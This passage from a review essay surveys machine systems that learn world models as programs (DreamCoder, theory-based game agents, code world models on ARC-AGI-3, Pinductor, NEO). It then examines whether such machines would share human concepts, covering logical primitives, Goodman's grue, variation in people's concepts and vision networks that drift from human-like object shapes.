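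Borrowing isn't the whole explanation, because language models fail on their own. GPT-4 needed a pool of competing hypotheses, code to test them and Bayesian weights to behave more like a person. This suggests that people think of a few possibilities, then check them against the evidence and revise the ones that remain, rather than search through thousands of programs.

The learner gets those possibilities from a language model trained on human text, so it doesn't explain why they occur to people in the first place. Adults have also learned from other people's words, so the language model could be a reasonable substitute for their background knowledge, up to a point, but it is a poor substitute for a four-year-old's. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open how minds develop adult abilities without such training data. They also note that the learner can't acquire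 concepts the language model doesn't already have, and that it is unlikely to explain fast judgements that people can't put into words.

A better test would use a network trained on roughly what a child sees and hears. If its suggestions also matched people's after only a few proposals, the match would be much harder to attribute to borrowed human ideas. Researchers could also use unfamiliar problems of a kind that people rarely describe in writing. Such evidence matters most for the theory of the child as hacker, because the theory is meant to explain how children build the concepts and techniques that an adult, or a language model trained on adults' writing, already has.

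## Machines that learn world models as programs

Most of the learners described so far are models of people. Researchers have also built systems that write programs to solve problems or master an unfamiliar environment, whether or not people would do it the same way. These systems' scores mean little unless we know what the designers supplied, because a system that starts with the right primitives has much less to learn.

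### A library that grows

Ellis, Wong and colleagues, in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that builds its own library while it solves problems. It typically receives 100 to 200 related tasks, each specified by a few examples, and repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. *Solving.* It searches for a short program that solves each task, starting with the programs that a neural network rates as most probable.
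2. *Compressing.* It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that they share, and adds the most useful pieces to the library.
3. *Dreaming.* It writes random programs with the enlarged library, runs them to create new tasks, and solves those tasks. It then trains the network on these solutions and on the earlier ones, so that the network gets better at suggesting programs.

The compressing phase minimises the total description length, which is the bits for the library plus the bits for all the solutions written with it. Suppose a piece of code takes 20 bits and occurs in five solutions, for a total of 100 bits. Storing it in the library takes 20 bits, and if each use then takes 4 bits, the total falls to 40. A piece of the same size that occurs only once would take 24 bits instead of 20, so the system leaves it out of the library.

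The library makes the search easier by shortening programs, and the network does so by narrowing the choices at each step. In the earlier example, 20 commands allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps. If new library functions cut the length to five steps, and the network narrows each choice to five likely functions, only 5⁵, or 3,125, programs remain.

Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing test problems, such as turning a full name into initials, within a ten-minute limit. After learning, it solved 79.6%. It also learned to solve nearly all the test problems in drawing pictures and building block towers, where none of the rival systems or reduced versions of DreamCoder solved more than 60%. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

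### Reading a learned function

In one set of tasks, DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers using a chain of library functions. The outline below shows a simplified version of the chain, with placeholder names for the functions.

```
f1(items, test) = every item that passes the test
f2(items)       = the item in f1(items, no other item is larger)
f3(items, n)    = f2(f1(items, at least n - 1 items are larger))
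f4(items)       = [f3(items, 1), f3(items, 2), f3(items, 3), ...]
```

For the list [4, 9, 2], f3 with n = 2 keeps 4 and 2, because each has at least one larger number in the list. It then uses f2 to pick the larger, 4. So f3 finds the nth largest number, and f4 sorts the list by finding the largest, the second largest and so on. With the learned library, DreamCoder's sorting program needs five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Written in the starting primitives, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

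Ellis and colleagues claim that such libraries are naturally interpretable. They are right in that a reader can unfold every function into the starting primitives, which people chose and understand. But Ellis and colleagues added names such as "maximum" and "nth largest" themselves after inspecting the library. They were experts who knew the training tasks, so their inspection doesn't show how easily another reader could work out what an unlabelled function does. The system also selects functions because they save space, so a function may not do something a person would think of as a single operation.

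DreamCoder started the list tasks with many useful functions built in, including *map*, which applies the same change to every item in a list. In a separate experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it only a few basic commands from an early version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and discovered *map* by identifying the procedure for moving through a list that is common to tasks such as doubling every number and subtracting one from every number. This took about five days on 64 processors, equivalent to nearly a year on one.

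DreamCoder also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It started with arithmetic and general list functions, built operations on vectors, and found a pattern shared by Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But the researchers gave it numerical data for one equation at a time, so it didn't have to decide which quantities to measure or which observations belonged together. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that most real data are far messier than their tasks. They would rather start future systems with richer resources, such as simulation engines, than have them learn everything from scratch.

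### Learning the rules of a video game

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to obtain rewards by trial and error, which can take millions of steps. In *theory-based reinforcement learning*, the agent instead infers the rules of its environment as a program and runs the program to plan its actions. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) introduced EMPA, an agent that works this way. EMPA closely matched people's learning efficiency on 90 Atari-style games, learning each new game in minutes of play.

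In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) extended the method to use written advice, since people rarely learn entirely alone. Their agent describes a game in a small language of object types, collisions, rewards, and conditions for winning or losing. A theory might be that yellow objects kill the player, green ones are worth a point, and the player wins when no green objects remain.

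Even with five objects, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories. The agent keeps 20 and revises them one rule at a time. To test a theory, it replays its recorded actions under that theory's rules and checks whether the same events occur. It plans with the most probable theory, but it also seeks out collisions for which the 20 theories predict different results.

Advice enters the calculation as a second kind of evidence:

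P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a theory, E is the agent's experience and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the theory would write that message. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.25 to yellow being deadly, and then reads "avoid yellow". If a player who believed yellow was deadly would be 30 times as likely to write this as one who didn't, the probability rises to about 0.91 before the agent has touched anything yellow.

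Colas and colleagues compared the agent with 120 people on ten games of four levels each. Learning from experience alone, the agent typically solved all ten games within ten lives, and people typically solved nine. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of lives needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. A standard deep reinforcement learning network solved no levels within ten lives. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model much weaker than current ones, never solved more than one level per game when acting on its own.

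The agent could also turn its best theory into advice, which helped human learners about as much as advice from people did. It had more trouble using some of the advice people wrote, such as "orange is like terminator". Wrong advice misled both people and the agent. In one game, a person and an agent were falsely warned about harmless green blocks, and both avoided them for the first three attempts.

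People and the agent learned at similar speeds but faced different problems. The researchers wrote the games in the same language that they gave the agent, so the correct theory was always one it could express. The agent also received a record of objects and events, while people saw coloured squares and had to interpret them. The agent had to learn the particular rules of each game, but it started with the idea that games consist of objects that collide, move and win points. The result therefore shows how quickly a learner can find the rules once it has a suitable language for them.

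### Language models that write the rules

Large language models can write programs in Python, which removes the need for a special language of game rules. A *code world model* is a program, usually written by a language model, that predicts how an environment responds to an action. *Code World Model* (2026) describes an early example, WorldCoder, in which a language model writes such a program and revises it while interacting with the environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can check these programs and reproduce their results exactly, but that each program covers only one environment.

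The system in *Schema* uses this approach to play unfamiliar games without instructions. The language model writes a program that models the game, and the system tests the program against every move so far. It then uses the program to search for a promising plan and carries it out one move at a time. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The system abandoned the rest of the plan, and the language model had to find a rule that explained both the change and all the earlier moves.

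The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games shown as coloured grids, in which a player must work out both the rules and the goal. Players score higher by completing more levels and by using fewer actions relative to people playing for the first time. With the language model Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, while the same model with ordinary coding tools scored 58.7%. Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

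An experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games tested whether the program itself helped. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when the language model described the game in prose instead of code. The score fell to 62.3% without the tests against earlier moves and to 59.2% without the search for plans. Programs therefore helped this model, but much of the benefit depended on how the system tested and used them.

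Results have changed with newer language models. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) compared several ways of playing the same 25 games in November 2026. In one version, the language model chose its moves without a world model in code. In another, the system automatically had the language model write a program and repair it after each wrong prediction. The table gives averages over three runs.

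| Language model | Score without program | Actions without program | Actions with automatic repair | Cost without program | Cost with automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 99.0% | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.9% | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.8% | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

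All four models can almost always complete these games without writing a program. In a game-by-game comparison, automatic repair reduced the number of actions by 4% to 14% but cost roughly three to seven times as much. The GPT models wrote programs even when doing so was optional, but the Claude models almost never did.

The public games had been available for months, and the researchers developed their system on some of them, so the scores could overstate how well it would do on other games. But language models have improved just as much on private games. Lehmann and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.51% on these in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a general-purpose setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

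An accurate program doesn't guarantee good play. In an earlier comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, programs with automatic repair correctly predicted 88% of ordinary moves, while programs written only at the player's request predicted 16%. Yet the version that wrote programs only on request scored higher, 88.5% to 83.1%. In one game, that version learned to reproduce the observed movements exactly but never discovered the goal. It planned for several wrong goals and completed no levels in 314 actions.

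*Schema* also reports a much larger test, MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours, the system visited 139 rooms and collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 gems for the 50 best human players. Early on, it learned that the player slides across ice until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

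After about 20,000 actions, the maze program had 2,012 lines, while a version that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Both would take a person a long time to read, but someone who wanted to know about ice could run and test the relevant part of the program.

Some systems also tidy their code, like the child as hacker. The system in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tells the language model to simplify and reorganise its program when progress stalls. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), added three requirements one at a time: to write a program, to simplify it and to check it. Lehmann and colleagues report that the version with checking did best in all four comparisons, but that requiring a program did not always help.

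### Worlds that are partly hidden

In many environments, an agent can observe only part of the state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system for such environments. A language model writes programs for how the environment starts, how it changes, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. Pinductor then simulates many guesses about the hidden state. It favors programs whose guesses lead to observations like the real ones, and prompts the language model to repair the parts that predict badly.

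People supply a description of the task, ten demonstrations, a way to measure how similar two observations are, and a list of what a state contains, such as a grid, a position and a carried object. The language model must infer how these things behave. The main baseline was POMDP Coder, a similar system that has access to the hidden states during learning.

On five small grid worlds, the two systems performed about equally well. Pinductor interacted with each environment for only three episodes after the demonstrations, but it performed comparably to DreamerV3, a neural network trained for a thousand episodes. The cycle of testing and repair was essential. In a grid with lava, Pinductor won 83% of the time, while a program that the language model wrote in a single attempt won 8%.

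Harder tasks exposed several different weaknesses:

- In a block-stacking task, Pinductor won 60% of the time and POMDP Coder won every time. The demonstrations didn't show what happens when the gripper reaches the end of the row, and Pinductor often failed to learn this later.
- On an easy version of the game Minesweeper, both systems won 67% of the time. On larger boards, every method that had to infer the positions of the mines failed, even when researchers supplied the correct rules. Winning required 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row, so the difficulty lay in tracking the hidden mines and planning.
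- In early tests on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where positions and speeds vary continuously, both systems did poorly. Some of the programs had the right form, but the systems struggled to find the right numbers.

The language model is also inconsistent. When Six and colleagues sent it the same request 50 times, it wrote a completely correct program for the block task only 36% of the time.

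A machine could write a small probabilistic program for each question and discard it afterwards, rather than maintain one program for everything it knows. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) describes related work by Wong and colleagues, in which a language model translates ordinary language into probabilistic programs that can use physics simulators and planners. Given a few sentences about a tug-of-war, such a system could write a program like the one at the start of this report and run it to answer a question about who is stronger.

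Hu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to placing objects safely. Their system simulates each placement with different plausible values for mass and friction, much as the intuitive physics engine runs slightly different versions of a tower. A model that interprets images can estimate these values and their uncertainty. But people supplied its physics engine, and the main tests used known objects with values chosen in advance. The system also doesn't yet revise its estimates based on the outcomes of its placements.

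### Primitives without names

All these systems begin with commands or concepts that people chose. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer (NEO), which is designed to avoid this. NEO learns from pairs of observations made before and after a change, with no description of what happened. It has a set of symbols that have no meaning at first. One neural network chooses a sequence of these symbols to explain each change, and a second network carries out the sequence. Training gradually gives each symbol a meaning.

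In the simplest test, an object moved up, down, left or right on a grid. NEO was trained on only a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves, and some moves never appeared on their own. To test whether it had learned reusable operations, the researchers had it infer a program from one pair of observations and apply that program to an object in a different place. NEO was correct 93% of the time on new combinations and 85% of the time on longer combinations of up to eight moves. Networks that represented the whole change with a single code scored almost zero.

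NEO had much more difficulty with longer programs in a test with multiplication. To explain how 73 became 273,750, for example, it had to find one multiplication by 2, one by 3 and four by 5. It applied such programs correctly to new numbers less than 4% of the time. Trying 1,024 candidate programs and taking the most common answer raised this to between 52% and 71%, which suggests that NEO had learned the basic operations but had trouble combining them. In a third test, it learned to explain edits to small photographs, such as brightening or rotating them.

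A person can interpret NEO's symbols only by watching what they do, because their meanings are encoded in the weights of a neural network. DreamCoder's functions, by contrast, can be broken down into simpler functions. If NEO's symbol 7 moves the object left in every example, a reader can label it "left". In the grid world, Baek and colleagues found that the learned symbols matched all the true operations, but they already knew what those operations were. In an unfamiliar domain, a reader would have to guess each symbol's meaning from examples.

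NEO's symbols also depend on how heavily it penalises long programs. It chooses the program length k that minimises λᵏ × error, so a larger λ penalises length more. Suppose two symbols, "left" and "down", explain a change with an error of 0.010, while one combined symbol does so with an error of 0.011. When λ is 1, NEO chooses the two symbols. When λ is 1.2, their score is 0.0144 and the combined symbol's is 0.0132, so NEO chooses the combined one. In the real experiment, raising λ to 1.2 made the symbols match the true operations poorly, and accuracy on new combinations fell from 98% to 16%. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the symbols are not guaranteed to correspond to concepts people can interpret.

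### From grids to robots and roads

The systems described here do best in domains with distinct objects and exact rules, such as lists, text, drawings and grid games. They can also handle small environments where some information is hidden. None has learned a single program that covers everyday physics, other people's goals and social life, even at the level of a young child.

Researchers are beginning to use code to model physical environments, usually for part of the problem. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a robot's software agent writes a small program containing only the facts that matter to its task, such as how far a particular drawer is open. The agent tries out its plans in the program before moving the robot. But the agent doesn't learn from data how objects move, and it needs a new program for each task.

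In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a language model writes programs that explain recorded motion. It starts by writing 24 general mechanisms based on standard mechanics and robotics courses, so the method relies heavily on existing human knowledge. Scenes with a lot of contact between objects are harder, and the model first has to write and debug separate physics code for them.

For self-driving cars, *CodeWAM* (2026) instead splits prediction between a program supplied by engineers and a neural network. The program calculates how the car would move under each possible plan, and the network then predicts from camera images what would happen around the car under that plan. A person can read the calculation of the car's motion, but the predictions about its surroundings come from the network's weights.

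## Whether such machines would share human concepts

Machines can learn accurate programs for small worlds, but accuracy alone doesn't mean that people would recognise the concepts inside them. The argument that they would depends on five premises:

1. People's concepts are like programs.
2. Designers can give a machine the same primitives and the same prior as people.
3. From the same data, the machine will then find the same programs.
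4. People share one set of concepts with each other.
5. The match survives when the machine learns to predict better than people do.

The argument works only if all five hold in the same domain. If each were 80% likely and independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%.

### Concepts that behave like rules

Some of the best evidence that people's concepts are like programs comes from the game in which people learn the meaning of "wudsy". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman used it to teach 108 concepts to 1,596 people in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). Each person saw up to 25 sets of coloured shapes, judged which shapes in each set were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Many people made mistakes for a while and then answered almost perfectly, as if they had suddenly found the rule.

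For the concepts that need only simple logic, such as "circle or blue", the best program learner explained 88% of the variation in people's answers to new sequences of examples. An exemplar model, which relies on similarity alone, explained 55%.

However, the researchers chose concepts that are easy to state as rules. Piantadosi and colleagues don't suggest that most human concepts take this form, and they accept that people may represent many everyday categories in other ways. Large language models without built-in logical primitives have also matched people at this task, so the evidence that people use rules is inconclusive even for these concepts.

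Goodman and colleagues propose more broadly that functions in a probabilistic language of thought can model all human concepts. Programs that give graded answers could represent both "dog" and "circle or blue". But such a language is so flexible that some program will fit whatever people do. The proposal is useful only in the stronger form that people's concepts are short programs built from a modest set of primitives that researchers can identify. There is good evidence for this with logical rules and lists of numbers, but little with concepts like "dog".

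### Which primitives people use

Designers must know what the human primitives are before they can give them to a machine. Piantadosi and colleagues compared logical languages, including one whose only logical primitive was NAND, which is true unless both of its inputs are true. NAND alone can express every rule of propositional logic, though the expressions are often long.

The table shows some results for the simple logical concepts. The last column shows how far each version was below the best one in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the version made people's answers.

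| Version of the learner | Variation in answers explained | Log-likelihood behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, IMPLIES, IF AND ONLY IF | 88% | 0 |
| AND, OR, NOT | 87% | 130 |
| NAND only | 84% | 519 |
| Best language, but no preference for short rules | 77% | 2,825 |
| Single features such as "blue", with no logic | 54% | 15,374 |

The large loss without a preference for short rules supports the kind of prior that program learners use. The results also suggest that people have more logical primitives than they strictly need. But the data could not distinguish between the top four languages, and a cautious statistical test found no reliable difference between the top two languages in this table.

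The NAND result shows that people's answers reveal little about their primitives. A learner whose only logical operation was NAND explained almost as much of the variation in those answers as the best learner did, though hardly anyone would propose that the mind has only that operation. A designer who gave a machine the wrong primitives might therefore not be able to tell from its answers.

The language that best fit all 108 concepts also had "there exists", "for all" and a primitive for "one or fewer", but it explained only 66% of the variation. Allowing statements about properties, such as "there is some colour that all the objects share", made the fit worse. People can understand that sentence, so the experiment measures which ideas come naturally when they learn from examples, rather than everything they can think.

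Models of other domains need different primitives. *Towards a universal language of concepts* describes one model built on logical operations and another on "number", "successor", "predecessor", "more" and "less". Nobody has a complete list of primitives for an adult's everyday concepts.

### New symbols within minutes

People's primitives may also change too quickly for a fixed list to capture them. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, studied how people learn *exclusive-or* ("one or the other, but not both"). Their participants saw 16 objects, each with a different combination of four coloured lights, and had to work out which belonged to a category. The researchers analysed data from the 44 people who finished and said they had not cheated.

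After an easy first category, 23 people learned three categories based on exclusive-or. The other 21 people learned categories based on AND and OR. Both groups then learned the same two test categories. The table counts the symbols in the shortest description of each test category, treating "light A is on" and "light A is off" as one symbol each.

| Test category | Symbols with exclusive-or | Symbols without it | Time after exclusive-or training | Time after other training |
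|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is on, and exactly one of B and C is on | 5 | 9 | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| A is on, and at least one of B and C is on | 5 | 5 | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

People with exclusive-or training learned the first category in about half the time. Tano and colleagues conclude that these learners had compiled a longer expression into a new symbol, much as a programmer turns repeated code into a function. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes.

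Each group was faster on the kind of category it had practised, but this may be because people expected more of the same, not because they gained a symbol. Tano and colleagues' model includes exclusive-or from the beginning, with a probability close to zero, and raises the probability as the symbol becomes useful. They treat this as equivalent to adding a new primitive. Either way, recent experience changed which concepts people found simple.

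A machine with a growing library of functions will add ones that suit its own tasks. A machine and a person could therefore start with the same primitives and later differ in which concepts they can express simply. To prevent this, designers would have to give the machine experience similar to a person's, as well as a similar starting library.

### Copying human biases directly

Designers may be able to avoid searching for primitives by training a machine to share people's preferences. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a program learner whose hypotheses are English sentences translated into Python. The researchers fitted the prior directly to human judgements by tuning a small network on top of a large pretrained model. They treat English as a rough substitute for the language of thought, though they acknowledge strong evidence that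 people can think without using the brain's language regions.

Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, tested whether neural networks could acquire human inductive biases from descriptions of tasks. They trained agents on tasks and their descriptions together. Some descriptions were written by people, who used ideas such as lines, shapes and letters, and others were programs produced by a program induction model. Both kinds made the agents' behaviour more human-like, and programs worked better when they drew on a library of abstractions.

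This is direct evidence that a library can pass on human preferences, because the agents started with none. But it is evidence about their behavior, and their knowledge is still in their weights, where nobody can read it as a program. Kumar and colleagues also say it is not yet known how well the method works in larger and more natural settings.

Descriptions can also lose distinctions that people make. In the wudsy game, some people learned a rule that required a single tallest object, and others learned a rule that allowed ties. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked what "wudsy" meant, people in both groups wrote "tallest". A machine that learned from those answers could not tell which rule each person had in mind.

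### Green and grue

If designers do succeed in giving a machine human primitives, there is some reason to expect it to find the same programs as people. In Piantadosi and colleagues' model, ten or fewer of the infinitely many possible rules held nearly all the probability at any moment. So two learners with the same language, prior and evidence would usually choose among the same few candidates.

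A different language can change the outcome completely, even if it can express the same ideas. The classic example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman who works on probabilistic programs). In one version, an object is *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. *Bleen* is defined the same way, with the colors swapped.

An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that the next emerald dug up in 2030 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

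Most people would say green is simpler than grue because grue mentions a date. The outline below shows both colours written in two languages, where "early" means that someone examined the object before 2030. Each "if … then … else" counts as one symbol.

```
# Language A has the symbols: green, blue, early, if
green:  green                               (1 symbol)
grue:   if early then green else blue       (4 symbols)

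# Language B has the symbols: grue, bleen, early, if
grue:   grue                                (1 symbol)
green:  if early then grue else bleen       (4 symbols)
```

In language B, green has the longer definition because it must mention the date. Each language has four symbols, so each symbol takes 2 bits. The shorter definition takes 2 bits and the longer one takes 8, so the shorter one is 2⁶, or 64, times as probable before any evidence.

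| | Prior odds | Odds after 10 green emeralds | Odds after 1,000 green emeralds | Prediction for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with language A | 64 to 1 for green | 64 to 1 for green | 64 to 1 for green | Green, with probability 0.98 |
| Learner with language B | 64 to 1 for grue | 64 to 1 for grue | 64 to 1 for grue | Blue, with probability 0.98 |

Examining more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help, because each observation is equally likely under both hypotheses. The two learners have the same evidence and both follow Bayes' rule, yet they confidently make conflicting predictions. An emerald examined in 2030 would settle this disagreement, but the same problem would arise with a learner whose colour concepts used a later date.

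Piantadosi and colleagues point out that exclusive-or raises a version of the same puzzle. "Red or square, but not both" is longer than "red or square" in a language with AND, OR and NOT, but they are equally long if exclusive-or is a primitive. They also note that complexity measures that allow for a fixed difference between languages nearly solve the problem. But the emerald example shows that this difference can matter even with plenty of data, if the prediction is about conditions nobody has observed yet.

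A defender of the shared-concepts argument could reply that nobody's mind works like language B. Human eyes respond to green light and have no detector for grue, and the same would be true of a machine with an ordinary camera. This reply works well for colours but less well for concepts such as "magnet" or "promise", because no sense organ determines which primitives a learner should use for them.

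Two learners with the same primitives can still learn different concepts if they search differently. MPL and Fleet, the two rule learners from the list experiments, could express the same programs but had trouble with different rules. MPL failed completely only on recursive rules, while Fleet failed completely mostly on rules with long descriptions. Rule and colleagues attribute much of the difference to MPL's techniques for revising programs. To share human concepts, a machine would therefore need search methods like people's as well as human primitives.

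### The same predictions from different parts

Two learners can also agree on every prediction and still have different concepts. In the magnetism example, the learner ended up with one category for magnets and another for iron. A learner whose language includes "not" could explain the same facts with different categories:

```
# Theory 1: f = magnets, g = iron
interacts(X, Y) if f(X) and f(Y)
interacts(X, Y) if f(X) and g(Y)
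interacts(X, Y) if interacts(Y, X)

# Theory 2: h = magnets and iron together, g = iron
interacts(X, Y) if h(X) and h(Y) and not (g(X) and g(Y))
```

With three magnets and five pieces of iron, theory 1 correctly predicts 18 interactions. Theory 2 starts with all 28 pairs of magnetic or iron objects and removes the ten pairs that contain only iron, which leaves the same 18. No test with these objects could show which theory a learner was using.

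Theory 2 has no symbol for magnets. A person who understood it could define a magnet as anything in h but not in g, so the translation is easy in this case. But the difference would affect what the learner found easy to discover next. A new law about magnets could use f in theory 1, but in theory 2 it would need "h and not g" every time, making it longer and less probable.

Logical rules have the same property. As Piantadosi and colleagues show, a language with only NAND can still express OR. For example, it can express "blue or circle" as

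```
(blue NAND blue) NAND (circle NAND circle)
```

The parts in brackets mean "not blue" and "not a circle", neither of which appears in "blue or circle". The two programs accept exactly the same objects.

A preference for short programs will rule out many roundabout versions of the same program, as long as the learner's language can express the shorter version. The preference doesn't distinguish between versions of similar length, and a large world model may have many of these. Agreement about predictions is therefore much easier to achieve and test than agreement about the parts of a program.

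### How people's concepts differ

A machine can share human concepts only if humans have a common set of concepts. People communicate well enough to suggest that their concepts are broadly alike. *Mind Melds* argues that sharing a language requires at least some conceptual alignment, and its main finding is that verbal labels increase that alignment. For example, people who sort colours into familiar groups such as "blue" and "red" should arrange them more similarly than people who do not use those groups.

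Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people's concepts agree. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about an animal and half about a politician. Each person answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and answered each one twice. They gave the same answer 88% of the time, so random guessing doesn't explain much of the variation between people.

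The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Their Bayesian method favors fewer groups unless the answers justify more. With four people, for instance, a single group has six times the prior probability of any particular split into two pairs. The method also allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found for each word | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
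| Chance that two random people belong to the same group | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The chance that two people have the same version of a concept depends on how many versions there are and how common each one is. If 50% of people had one version of "finch", 30% had a second and 20% had a third, two people chosen at random would have the same version with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. They usually expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers produced 6 to 11 groups for each animal, close to the result from the similarity questions.

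People's concepts may differ less than the groups suggest, because judgments of similarity depend on what a person has in mind. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim in the sea. Two people could know the same facts about penguins but weigh them differently. In the second experiment, people mostly agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They might have had different ideas of seals, or only different ideas of gracefulness. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but also expect that a more varied group of people or harder questions would reveal more differences.

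The experiments are good evidence that people's concepts vary in detail, but they don't show that people disagree about which animals are seals. A machine could share the common core of a concept and still differ from any user in the details, as another person would. The variation is a bigger problem for designers who fit a machine to average human judgements. Marti and colleagues cite an earlier warning that a group's average may not resemble any of its members, so the machine could end up with a version of a concept that nobody has.

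People can also reach different concepts from identical evidence. In the wudsy game, everyone given the same list saw the same examples in the same order. For the rule "not one of the largest or smallest", a few people found the right answer early, while many others kept making the same mistakes as each other. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that people who fail to find a complicated rule often settle on a simpler one that is nearly right. A machine that learned the correct rule would have the same concept as only some of the people who had seen the same data.

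### When better predictions are less human

A machine that starts with human concepts might lose them as it improves, but this need not happen in domains with exact rules that people can find. Someone who has learned the rule for doubling every number in a list can already predict every output perfectly, so a machine could be faster or more reliable but could not have a more accurate rule.

The match between machine and human concepts is harder to preserve where people approximate. Exact physics matched people's judgements about block towers less well than a noisy simulation did. In the game Zendo, extra computing improved a program learner's answers but eventually made them less like people's.

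These results are weaker evidence about concepts. The exact simulator for the towers contained the same blocks, positions and gravity as the noisy one, so a person could understand its predictions while disagreeing with them. A machine can therefore become more accurate than people by making fewer errors with the same concepts, which would not weaken the argument that such machines would share human concepts.

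Comparisons of object shapes are a better test, because they look at what a system represents as well as the answers it gives. According to the game-engine theory, people use a crude body to predict an object's movements and a detailed shape to recognise it. Experiments by Yichen Li and others suggest that the body partly fills in any notches in an object's outline. The evidence comes from two tasks:

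- In the *collision task*, 178 people watched one polygon move towards another, which then disappeared. They pressed a key when they thought the two had collided. The real collision times were matched, but people responded about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving polygon was heading for a notched side.
- In the *change task*, 50 people saw a polygon, a blank screen and then another polygon, and said whether the shape had changed. They were worse at noticing a small triangle added inside a notch than one added to a part that stuck out.

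In *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) gave the change task to seven segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. The networks also responded less to changes inside notches. Smaller networks filled in the notches more, as people seem to. Larger ones followed the outline more precisely, which made them better at segmentation but less like people.

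In a larger follow-up, *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) added the collision task and tracked networks as they trained. They tested 16 networks from four families, with 3.7 million to 391 million parameters each. They took the shapes that each network found in the first frame, moved them at the true speed and recorded when the shapes touched.

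| Stage of training | Shape that the network finds | Effect of a notch on predicted collision time |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Notches mostly filled in | Larger than in people |
| Middle | Notches partly filled in | About the same as in people |
| Late | Notches followed closely | Smaller than in people |

All 16 networks matched people's average effect at some stage of training. At that stage, the best ones were within 5 to 8 milliseconds of people whose data the researchers had not used to choose the stage. Larger networks reached it sooner. In one family, the largest network was closest to people after 102 training steps and the smallest after 202. Large networks therefore also form human-like shapes but quickly move past them, which corrects the simplest reading of the earlier study.

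Both studies used flat polygons, and the collision test gave the networks the correct speeds. The networks also matched people only on the average effect. In people, the effect grew from about 21 to 53 milliseconds as the time before the collision increased, which a network that sees a single still image can't reproduce. A simple geometric method for filling in notches, with one setting fitted to human data, matched the average effect to within 1.6 milliseconds. The networks therefore describe people's judgements no better than a formula does. They are useful because they show that ordinary training can produce human-like shapes and then replace them with more accurate ones.

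These networks don't learn programs, and a program learner could keep both a crude body and a detailed shape for each object, as people apparently do. But if designers rewarded only accurate predictions, training would not favour keeping the body once the learner had enough computing power to use the shape. When a system's judgements should agree with people's, Gizdov and colleagues suggest using the system from an earlier stage of training. This works only if the designers are willing to give up some accuracy.

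The pattern extends beyond polygons. Gizdov and colleagues cite research in which more accurate image recognition networks used less human-like visual strategies, and in which larger language models were worse at predicting how long people take to read words. The mismatch is more serious when better performance depends on ideas that people don't have, as with some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. In that case, removing errors from human concepts would not be enough to reach the machine's level.

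### Where the premises hold

The evidence for each premise varies by domain.

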